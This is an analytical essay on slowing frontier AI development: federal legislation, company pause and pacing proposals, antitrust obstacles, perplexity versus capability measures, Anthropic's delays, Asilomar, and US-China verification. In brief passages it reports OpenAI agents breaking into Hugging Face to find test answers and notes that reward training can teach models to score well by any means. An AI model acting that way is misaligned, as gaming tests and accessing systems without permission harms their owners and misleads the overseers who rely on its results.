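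The obvious bargain, a strict federal law in exchange for fewer state ones, is difficult to reach. In a letter of September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and many other organisations asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further (ARI, 2026). They fear that Congress will replace strong state laws with something weaker. Republicans who want one national rule are unlikely to let states go further, and Democrats are unlikely to give up state laws for a promise of future standards.

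Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced. In the new Senate, opponents can still block a bill unless 60 senators vote to end debate. Trump could veto any bill that passed, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. He called AI safety warnings a "hoax" in September. When reporters asked why anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he said, "Because they're outstanding people." A binding federal law in 2027 therefore probably requires either his support or a much larger incident than any so far.

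Congress can move quickly after a disaster. In 2008 it passed a $700 billion bank rescue 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, said in September that the Senate should return to Washington if AI caused a catastrophe before the election. In *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026), he argues for setting the rules before something "horrifying" happens. Acting beforehand matters more for AI than it did for the banks, because money could still rescue a bank afterward.

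## Attempts by companies to slow down together

AI companies could agree among themselves to slow down without waiting for Congress. Between June and November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed several ways to do this, but by early December they had announced no shared limit, and both companies had kept building stronger models. Antitrust law is one obstacle, and the companies also disagree about what a limit should measure.

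### Three proposals in one summer

On June 4 Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way of pausing, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic made the call at the end of *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark mostly describe how much of the company's research AI was already doing. In one regular test, Claude has to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. People still chose which problems to work on, but Favaro and Clark expected the human advantage there to shrink too.

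Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, though they did not propose to stop. They wrote that Anthropic expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. For a pause to work, well-funded companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and check on each other. Someone would also have to decide what starts the pause, what ends it, and who settles disputes. Favaro and Clark think checking would be harder than it was for nuclear missiles, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Anthropic could pause alone immediately, but in their view that would only change which company was in front.

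These conditions are sensible but so demanding that Anthropic could spend years supporting a pause without having to begin one. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the call was genuine and guessed that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

The next proposal came from staff at rival companies, who published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei among the signers, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately.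 They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but didn't yet ask any company to slow down.

The signers meant different things by pacing. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival depended on slowing the race. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he and most of the other signers he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". This position makes sense for someone who expects AI to make research many times faster and wants to limit that speedup. The 1,200 signatures therefore show wide agreement that there should be a way to slow AI development, but much less agreement about when to use it.

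Company heads also gave qualified support. The day after the statement appeared, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped with its wording and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. Hassabis said in January that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, but the accord he signed for xAI in September 2026 sets no limit on speed.

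On September 12 Amodei turned the general idea into a plan with three steps:

1. Every frontier company takes in embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination is "legally challenging".
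3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He doesn't mean that companies should stop training models. He thinks the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly if slowing down gained even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and researchers spent that time on alignment. His own company's delays can be compared with that year or two.

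Some people rejected the plan because they thought the danger was imaginary, including President Trump, who called AI safety warnings a "hoax" that month. Häggström rejected it because he wanted the companies to stop.

### Two more on November 30

In his second essay, Amodei asked for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also limit the pace of frontier AI development generally and prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which people play no part.

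It is hard to draw a line short of that, because companies have used AI for years to make their chips' calculations more efficient or to write code that filters data. Amodei's solution is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially.

A waiting period would apply without anyone having to prove a model dangerous, the step at which Anthropic's own thresholds had failed. Officials would have to establish that the model was significantly more capable, when its training ended, and what the company did with it during the waiting period. Only someone inside the company could find out the last of these.

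On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed evolving limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. Under their proposal, companies could pass each threshold only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up that control.

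Downes (2026), in the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The complaint is partly fair, because a limit that can loosen as confidence grows will face constant pressure to loosen, and the people whose confidence matters most work for the companies. But Altman and Brockman pointed to a scale on which limits could be set, and requiring safeguards before the next step is a real constraint if someone outside the companies judges them.

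### The law on agreements between competitors

A pause that every company joined might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890, the foundation of American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms under the *rule of reason*, but they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a promise between competitors to limit output is a standard example of a per se violation. A joint pause looks much like such a promise, because the companies agree not to develop and release products.

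The danger depends on how the companies arrange it. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The other developers hear of it and pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead considers several versions:

| Version | Antitrust risk | Weakness as a pause |
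|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, since there is no agreement | Rivals may carry on |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Intermediate, since one company's failed test still stops the others | Depends on the auditor |
| The companies sign a formal agreement | High | Least likely to survive in court |

Companies can trust a pause only if it includes firm commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating. Each of these would also help to prove in court that the companies had made an agreement.

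Safety isn't a reliable defence either. An American engineering association once banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more open to the safety argument for AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who were never the companies' customers. But companies would still risk years of litigation, triple damages, and suits by state attorneys general, who aren't bound by federal promises of leniency.

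Even a public offer to cooperate can create legal trouble. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, which printed newspaper coupons, of inviting its only major rival to collude. On a call with stock analysts, its chief executive had set out the terms on which it would end a price war. An executive who offers to slow AI development for the sake of human survival has a more sympathetic reason, but lawyers will still have the Valassis case in mind.

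This suspicion is reasonable. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American car makers of conspiring for years to delay pollution controls, under an arrangement they presented as cooperative research. The companies settled without admitting to it. AI companies could likewise use a safety agreement to avoid the expense of competing, or to keep out a newcomer that hadn't joined.

Felstead wants a narrow antitrust exemption. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. They could use it to say when a pause would fall under the rule of reason, but guidance wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. The president can also sponsor voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers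 coordinate during the pandemic. But the act is meant to help the country produce what its defence needs, so using it for an agreement to produce less would be legally risky.

Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute requiring every developer to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Amodei's waiting period would avoid the antitrust problem in the same way. The companies can lobby for such a law together without much antitrust risk, since the courts protect joint appeals to government, such as the July statement. So the companies need Congress, or at least a president willing to test the limits of an old law.

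### Perplexity as a speedometer

Even if the law allowed an agreement, the companies would still need to know when they had reached the limit. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, points out that Amodei's September proposal did not say how to measure the pace. On November 22, Pachocki (2026) proposed a way to measure it in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining it repeatedly predicts the next token, giving each possibility a probability. *Perplexity* measures how well it predicts text it hasn't seen before. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, which they also call the pretraining *loss*:

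log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the text, and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave the three tokens in a text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the log-perplexity is about 0.77. Undoing the logarithm gives a perplexity of about 2.15, so the model was roughly as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.15 equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of zero.

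Pachocki argues that this simple number follows something fundamental. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well, and he thinks the many other techniques in AI mostly harness the intelligence that this training produces. OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. Pachocki published the results, although they show competitors where OpenAI stands:

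| Log-perplexity | Average probability given to the right token | Model or capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative capabilities, which Pachocki expects |

(The averages are geometric and assume natural logarithms.)

Under the proposal in his essay, companies would set common limits using perplexity and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

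Perplexity has one clear advantage over computing power, the measure used in SB 53 and other laws, because a limit on perplexity would catch a more efficient model as well as a bigger one. Companies are learning to get more from the same computing, so capabilities can still grow under a limit on computing. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report, quotes Sam McCandlish of Anthropic as saying that most of the Claude models released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less. SB 53's threshold is 10²⁶.

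A limit on perplexity would miss progress made after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scores about the same on perplexity as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Over roughly the same period, the time horizons of frontier models grew from minutes to hours. A limit set a little beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have permitted nearly all of that growth, because it came from later stages of training and from letting models reason at length. Pachocki acknowledges that such reasoning doesn't reduce perplexity.

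OpenAI's figures are also fairly fragile. The company has little held-out code to test on, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. Yudkowsky raised the deeper problem that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level, so someone who sets a limit at 0.70 has to guess what a model at 0.69 could do.

### Kaplan's reply

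Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic to publish its own figures or explain why perplexity was a poor measure. On December 4 Anthropic's chief science officer did both in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He released the company's loss curve and offered to work with others on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it as a limit.

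He begins with *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well. It teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code, and the pretraining loss doesn't register it. Kaplan compared some older OpenAI models using Anthropic's internal index of general capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
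| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 looks like the most advanced of the four by loss alone, but o1 and o3 both scored higher on the index. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The difference between GPT-4o and o3 was obvious to people who used them, even if OpenAI could dispute an index that its rival designed.

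Companies could also manipulate the measured loss. They normally want it to be low, but under a cap they would want it to look higher than it was, and they could change the mix of training data or the format of the test to raise it. Each company tests on its own private code, so the slopes can be compared between companies but the levels can't. A common public test would fix this until its text leaked into someone's training data.

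Kaplan's last objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path". Rewarding a model for high scores can teach it to get them by any means. The concern is plausible, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face looking for the answers to a test.

He would rather combine several measures, covering general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. This is harder to game and closer to what people fear. But the companies could argue about each measure, and they would have to decide what happens when only one is over the limit. Pachocki had also allowed for other measurements alongside perplexity, so the two companies are closer than they appear in the exchange. A reasonable first agreement might use perplexity as an early warning and require the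 wider tests whenever it falls sharply.

### How fast Anthropic was moving

METR's November 5 assessment shows how difficult one of Kaplan's preferred measures is in practice. Its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before applies to well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined.

The uncertainty matters if anyone wants to base a limit on this figure. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3, Anthropic now makes as much progress in a year as it once made in about 16 months. At the high end, it makes three years' worth. A rule that applied when the pace of progress doubled would be far from taking effect at the low end, but long overdue at the high end. Progress may also be faster on well-specified tasks than on choosing research questions, where people still had an advantage. Because of Anthropic's redactions, a rival asked to slow down on the basis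 of METR's estimate couldn't check it.

Still, the direction is clear enough, and Anthropic's own figures support it. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. According to 机器之心, the November model is well ahead of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable released model, and has a much lower pretraining loss.

OpenAI's models also improved faster in 2026 than they had before. Altman and Brockman wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. By November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra and had a stronger model in reserve. Pausing for a while and still improving quickly over the year is roughly what Ball said the signers had in mind.

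### What a fortnight and six weeks can buy

Two of the measures Amodei announced on November 30 directly limit Anthropic's speed. One is a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research, and the other is a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei would extend the pretraining delay if necessary.

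METR's doubling time for time horizons, 3.6 months or about 109.5 days, gives a sense of scale. In *d* days, the time horizon grows by a factor of

2^(d / 109.5)

The last column of the table starts from the 27 hours that METR measured for the best public models.

| Length of delay | Growth over that time | A 27-hour time horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% | 29.5 hours |
| Six weeks | 30% | 35 hours |
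| 60 days | 46% | 39 hours |
| 90 days | 77% | 48 hours |

This is how much growth the delay would postpone if it stopped all progress. But each of Anthropic's measures delays only one step, and the rest of the work continues.

During the 14 days, for example, researchers can go on using the previous model. Suppose that it makes them twice as fast as they would be without AI, and that the new one would make them 2.5 times as fast (both figures are illustrative). They then work at 80% of the speed they could have reached, and lose only a fifth of the time, or 2.8 days. The general formula is

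days lost = length of wait × (1 − old speed / new speed)

A wait of 60 to 90 days would set them back 12 to 18 days. By the same formula, if the new model made researchers four times as fast instead of 2.5, the 14-day wait would set them back seven days. Amodei's rule thus has the advantage of slowing a company most when a new model would speed up its research most, which is the situation he is worried about.

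The effect of the pretraining delay is harder to assess, but it probably sets back the frontier as a whole by well under six weeks. The next model would arrive a full six weeks late only if Anthropic could not use the time for anything else. It can continue reinforcement learning on models it has already pretrained, and the Claude Sonnet figures show how much that can add. Its researchers can also improve their methods while they wait, so a run that starts in January may produce a better model than one started in November would have. Rivals also have no reason to pause their own work.

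Even losing a full six weeks would offset little of the acceleration. If Anthropic's models now make two years of progress in a year, measured at the earlier pace, losing six weeks would reduce that to about 1.77 years. Six weeks is also only 6% to 12% of the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain for alignment.

Amodei is right that six weeks is a large part of Anthropic's lead. The best argument for slowing down together is that a company acting alone can give up much of its lead and gain the world very little time, because the lead was short to begin with.

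### Token gesture or pilot project?

Häggström was nearly speechless at the offer of 14-day waits. He assumes that Anthropic would no longer be able to stop its AI after six more generations of Claude, and that nothing advances during the waits. The policy would then delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days, less than three months. He had previously compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car in fog from 90 km/h to 50, but now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

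His calculation and metaphor hold up fairly well. At the illustrative research speeds above, six waits would gain 17 days, so the figure of 84 days is generous to Anthropic. If each generation takes four months, a wait that stopped everything for 14 days would slow the car to 81 km/h, while one that delayed progress by 2.8 days would slow it only to 88 km/h.

Mowshowitz objects to Amodei's belief that good engineering practice and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but says Amodei asserts the same of future systems without arguing for it. If Amodei is wrong, extra weeks of better practice won't be enough. Mowshowitz also finds Anthropic's record of making sacrifices mixed, because the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little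 choice.

Commenters on the LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) discussed whether the pretraining delay was real. One asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining a new model and be moving its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Kaplan's chart, published four days later, makes this suspicion more reasonable, because it shows a much stronger model from November. But the delay could still have been real, since Anthropic might otherwise have begun pretraining another model.

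Anthropic's defenders there answered that faking a pause would be a foolish way to lose people's trust, and that someone inside the company would probably expose it. They also pointed out that Anthropic was moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which is a sacrifice regardless of the run's original schedule. Embedded evaluators could give a better answer than either side if Anthropic let them publish the run's planned start date.

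The strongest defence of the 14-day wait is that it tests a method. Amodei calls it an experiment and a first small step. Nobody knows whether a company can keep its best model away from its own researchers, whether staff will find ways around the rule, or how to decide if a piece of work improves future capabilities. Anthropic can learn this from a short wait without giving up much, and a legislature could then write a 60-day rule with some confidence that it would work. But this justifies the experiment only if Anthropic publishes what it learns, including any failures, and then accepts a wait long enough to matter.

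### The biologists who stopped

Researchers have paused promising work together before. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, objected, and Berg postponed the experiment. Over the next two years, joining DNA from different organisms became much easier, and other biologists began to worry too.

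In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. As far as anyone knows, biologists around the world complied.

About 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium with graded precautions. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and for some work the bacteria had to be too weak to survive outside it. The participants agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders in 1976. It relaxed them over the following years as evidence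 grew that most of the work was safer than people had feared.

The recombinant DNA moratorium is a counterexample to the claim that scientists never hold back. It resembles pacing more than a halt, because most molecular biology continued and the researchers used the time to design safeguards. Berg's decision to hold back in 1971 suggests that one person's restraint can make collective restraint easier to achieve.

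The biologists had several advantages that AI companies lack. They could name the experiments they feared, whereas a training run produces a general-purpose model whose dangerous abilities may appear only afterwards. They could test whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory, but no one has a comparable test for whether a monitored AI system would stay under control. Few laboratories could do the work, and a scientist who broke the moratorium could get credit for the results only by publishing them, while an AI company can profit from a secret model by using it for its own research.

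The researchers in 1974 also had less money at stake than AI companies do now. Most worked at universities on public grants, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. They lost some prestige by delaying, but they didn't put hundreds of billions of dollars in leases at risk. The government agency that funded their work could also enforce the rules.

Competition soon tested those rules. By 1977 several teams were racing to clone the gene for insulin, which had obvious commercial value, and researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and said they had misunderstood the approval process. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists at public institutions should agree on precautions with the wider public as early as possible, because it is too late once corporate scientists dominate a field.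 By that standard, AI companies are trying to reach an agreement like Asilomar's after their industry has already formed, and they will probably need a government to do what the NIH did.

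## Restraint between rival states

The American biologists who paused their work in 1974 could leave enforcement to an agency of their own government, but no agency has authority over both the United States and China. The reason American executives and officials give most often against the country slowing down is that China would continue.

### The argument in its strongest form

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. He saw no way to persuade them to stop, because the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce a halt. In November, he repeated that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

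The argument against an American halt is strongest if powerful AI brings a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that its holder could dominate every other state. A government that censors and jails its critics might then hold power everywhere, permanently. After an American halt, dangerous AI would still be developed, but the decisions about it would fall to developers whom Americans can't sue, subpoena or vote out. If democracies lead, they can shape the rules and norms for AI, as Anthropic argues, and use their lead to take more care.

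President Trump says "whoever wins AI, wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He argues that a slightly better model doesn't obviously lead to military domination, because manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. And if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he asks why we should assume the United States will still control it.

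Even for people who accept the danger, the case against America slowing down depends on four further conditions. China must be close enough to take the lead and determined to race whatever America does. Americans must use their lead for safety, and there must be no agreement that each side could verify.

### How far behind China is

Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). They trail on broader measures, and Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that they had been about seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023.

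A seven-month lag meant a twofold gap in time horizons when they doubled every seven months, but at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, it means a gap of about 3.8 times. American companies also delay releasing their strongest models, so comparisons of released models probably understate their lead.

China is further behind in chips. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He has also said that Chinese companies need two to four times the computing power to get the same results, according to CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. Bessent said in November 2026 that China's chip industry was "probably many years behind", though he was defending his government's chip policy at the time. Brookings describes how Chinese companies have responded by getting more out of the chips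 they have.

Some of China's progress may depend on America's. In September, the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of *distilling* American models, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use the technique. If the agencies are right, an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese developers would have weaker models to copy. China could still catch up with a much slower America, but pulling ahead would be harder.

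### Would China race regardless?

Chinese leaders talk about caution more than President Trump does. During his September visit to Washington, Xi Jinping said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. In *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026), the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, says the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes".

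A country that is behind has good reason to recommend slowing down, so these statements are weak evidence. China's spending and its model releases are more informative. Its AI start-ups have far less capital than their American competitors, and they release many of their models for anyone to download, which would be a strange choice if the aim were world domination. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But a government that wanted to race and lacked the chips might behave much the same way until it had them.

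In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent that is certain to race, but they deny that China is certain to race and argue that America's conduct affects what China does. They describe the view they oppose with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, which can also be used to test how much influence America would need over China's choice for holding back to make sense. Each side scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one side races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0.

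Let *r* be the chance that China races if America races, and *h* the chance that it races if America holds back. America does better by holding back if

3(1 − h) > 2r + 4(1 − r)

which simplifies to r > 0.5 + 1.5h. If China would certainly race against a racing America, holding back pays only if it cuts the chance of a Chinese race below one in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose the scores only to rank the outcomes, so one in three isn't an estimate. But the calculation shows that America would need a great deal of influence to make restraint worthwhile if losing is as bad as the advocates of racing believe. A good example probably wouldn't be enough without inspections, or some threat of consequences for a side that cheats.

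### What a lead can buy

If America slows down and China doesn't, the time America gains can't exceed its lead. Suppose China is seven months behind and both countries have been advancing at the same pace. If American companies slow to half speed, China catches up in 14 months. By then the Americans have done seven months' worth of work, so they have gained seven months. At three-quarters speed, China takes 28 months to catch up, and the gain is again seven months.

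Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for alignment research. A seven-month lead can't provide that unless an agreement or a shortage of chips slows China down too. That helps explain why he asks for both.

Americans also probably would not use their lead to slow down for safety. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A government that reasons this way would never slow down, since doing so would always shrink its lead. No single company can use the national lead either, because the American companies are only a few months apart. The best evidence that a company will give up some of its own lead for safety is Anthropic's six-week delay, which is about a fifth of the seven-month American lead.

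Extra time for alignment would also leave several dangers of a race untouched. *Against racing to AGI* lists five possible catastrophes, meaning events that kill at least 100 million people or are comparably bad:

1. Misaligned AI takes power.
2. A person or group uses obedient AI to dominate everyone else.
3. A state goes to war to stop a rival from building AI first.
4. Rapid disruptions add up until societies can't recover.
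5. People gradually hand over so much to AI that they lose control, even though each system does what its users want.

If each of the five dangers had a 5% chance of occurring and they were independent (illustrative assumptions), the chance of at least one would be about 23%. Solving alignment completely would remove the first danger but reduce the total only to about 19%. An advocate of racing could answer that the second danger depends on who wins, which is why they want America to win. This is fair, although a democratic government that could dominate the world might not remain democratic for long.

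*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says most about war. Nobody can count AI capability the way they can count planes and missiles, so two states could each believe they were stronger. Each might also fear that the other's AI would soon be able to find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving it unable to retaliate against a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon thinks simple countermeasures would prevent even a superintelligence from finding them.

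People who want America to race China have a problem whether or not Fearon is right. If he is right, an AI lead is less likely to be decisive, and coming second is less terrible than they suppose. If he is wrong, the losing state has a reason to attack before the winner finishes. Nuclear weapons should make such an attack very unattractive, however, so war is more plausible in a crisis, when leaders are frightened and have little time.

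### How inspectors could check a limit

Suppose that the two governments agreed to forbid training runs above a certain size. They could check compliance in three steps.

Rival states that agreed to restraint would start by counting advanced chips. A few companies make nearly all of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A register could list each chip's owner and location. A chip could help confirm its location by replying to computers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply must come from nearby.

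Next, they would monitor the data centres. Under the assumptions used earlier for SB 53, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly 32,000 chips running for 90 days. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the site needs about 45 megawatts, as much as 37,000 American homes use. Satellites can photograph the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, and inspectors can compare them with what the owner has declared.

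A large data centre looks the same from above whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would have to examine the computing itself. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should regularly save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would declare its training runs, and inspectors would pick chips at random and repeat short stretches of the work to check that the fingerprints matched. If 1% of the chips were working on a secret run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Sampling can't find chips that are missing from the register, so the method also requires an accurate count of chips.

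| Step | What exists in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | American export licences, and some tracking by manufacturers | Smuggled chips, and those China makes itself |
| Monitor data centres | Satellite images, and American rules for some overseas sites | Small or scattered sites |
| Inspect training runs | Research proposals and prototypes | Companies' secrets, and methods nobody has tried at scale |

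The newest of these measures is a US rule of November 2026. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran and certain other countries must now identify their end users. Exporters also face extra licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. This gives Washington part of a register, but the rule doesn't let anyone inspect data centres inside China or the United States, where an agreement would matter most.

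Better algorithms weaken all three steps. If the computing needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, which is close to common estimates, then after two years developers could do the work of those 32,000 chips with about 3,600. The site would need five megawatts and would be hard to tell from an ordinary data centre. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more sites and more innocent users under inspection.

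Open-weight models pose a different problem because others can remove their safeguards and improve them with far less computing than the original training. An agreement would therefore have to limit both training and the release of weights. China would lose the most from a limit on release, since Chinese developers make the best open-weight models and Xi presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI.

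Inspections could slow the largest training runs, which usually produce the most capable models first, and make secret runs expensive. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures, and having countries with national AI institutes jointly develop the technical capacity for verification. This work would take time, and the two governments could start it before agreeing to a limit.

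### Export controls as a bargaining matter

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Amodei wants it to keep doing so while it seeks an agreement. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that in September Amodei also asked the US to withhold chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres outside China.

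Chip controls can help an agreement by protecting the lead that would let America slow down safely and by giving America something to trade. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to build any and accepted inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. America could likewise offer China better chips for data centres that China opened to inspectors.

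But controls also give China a reason to build chips that no outsider can count. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the controls as unilateral measures to slow China down, and Chinese officials understandably see them the same way. Speaking to the Associated Press, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked, if America wants China's cooperation on safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

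America's offer of chips in return for inspections may also be losing value, so the best time for the exchange is before China can do without American chips. The best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and Bessent reported "a paucity of orders" for it as China builds its own chip industry. If Chinese chips really are many years behind, the Chinese government is accepting much worse chips to avoid depending on America. It would probably want more than a few licences in return for inspections. America could offer more advanced chips, but it would lose part of its lead if China took them and then cheated.

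### Talks and declarations in 2026

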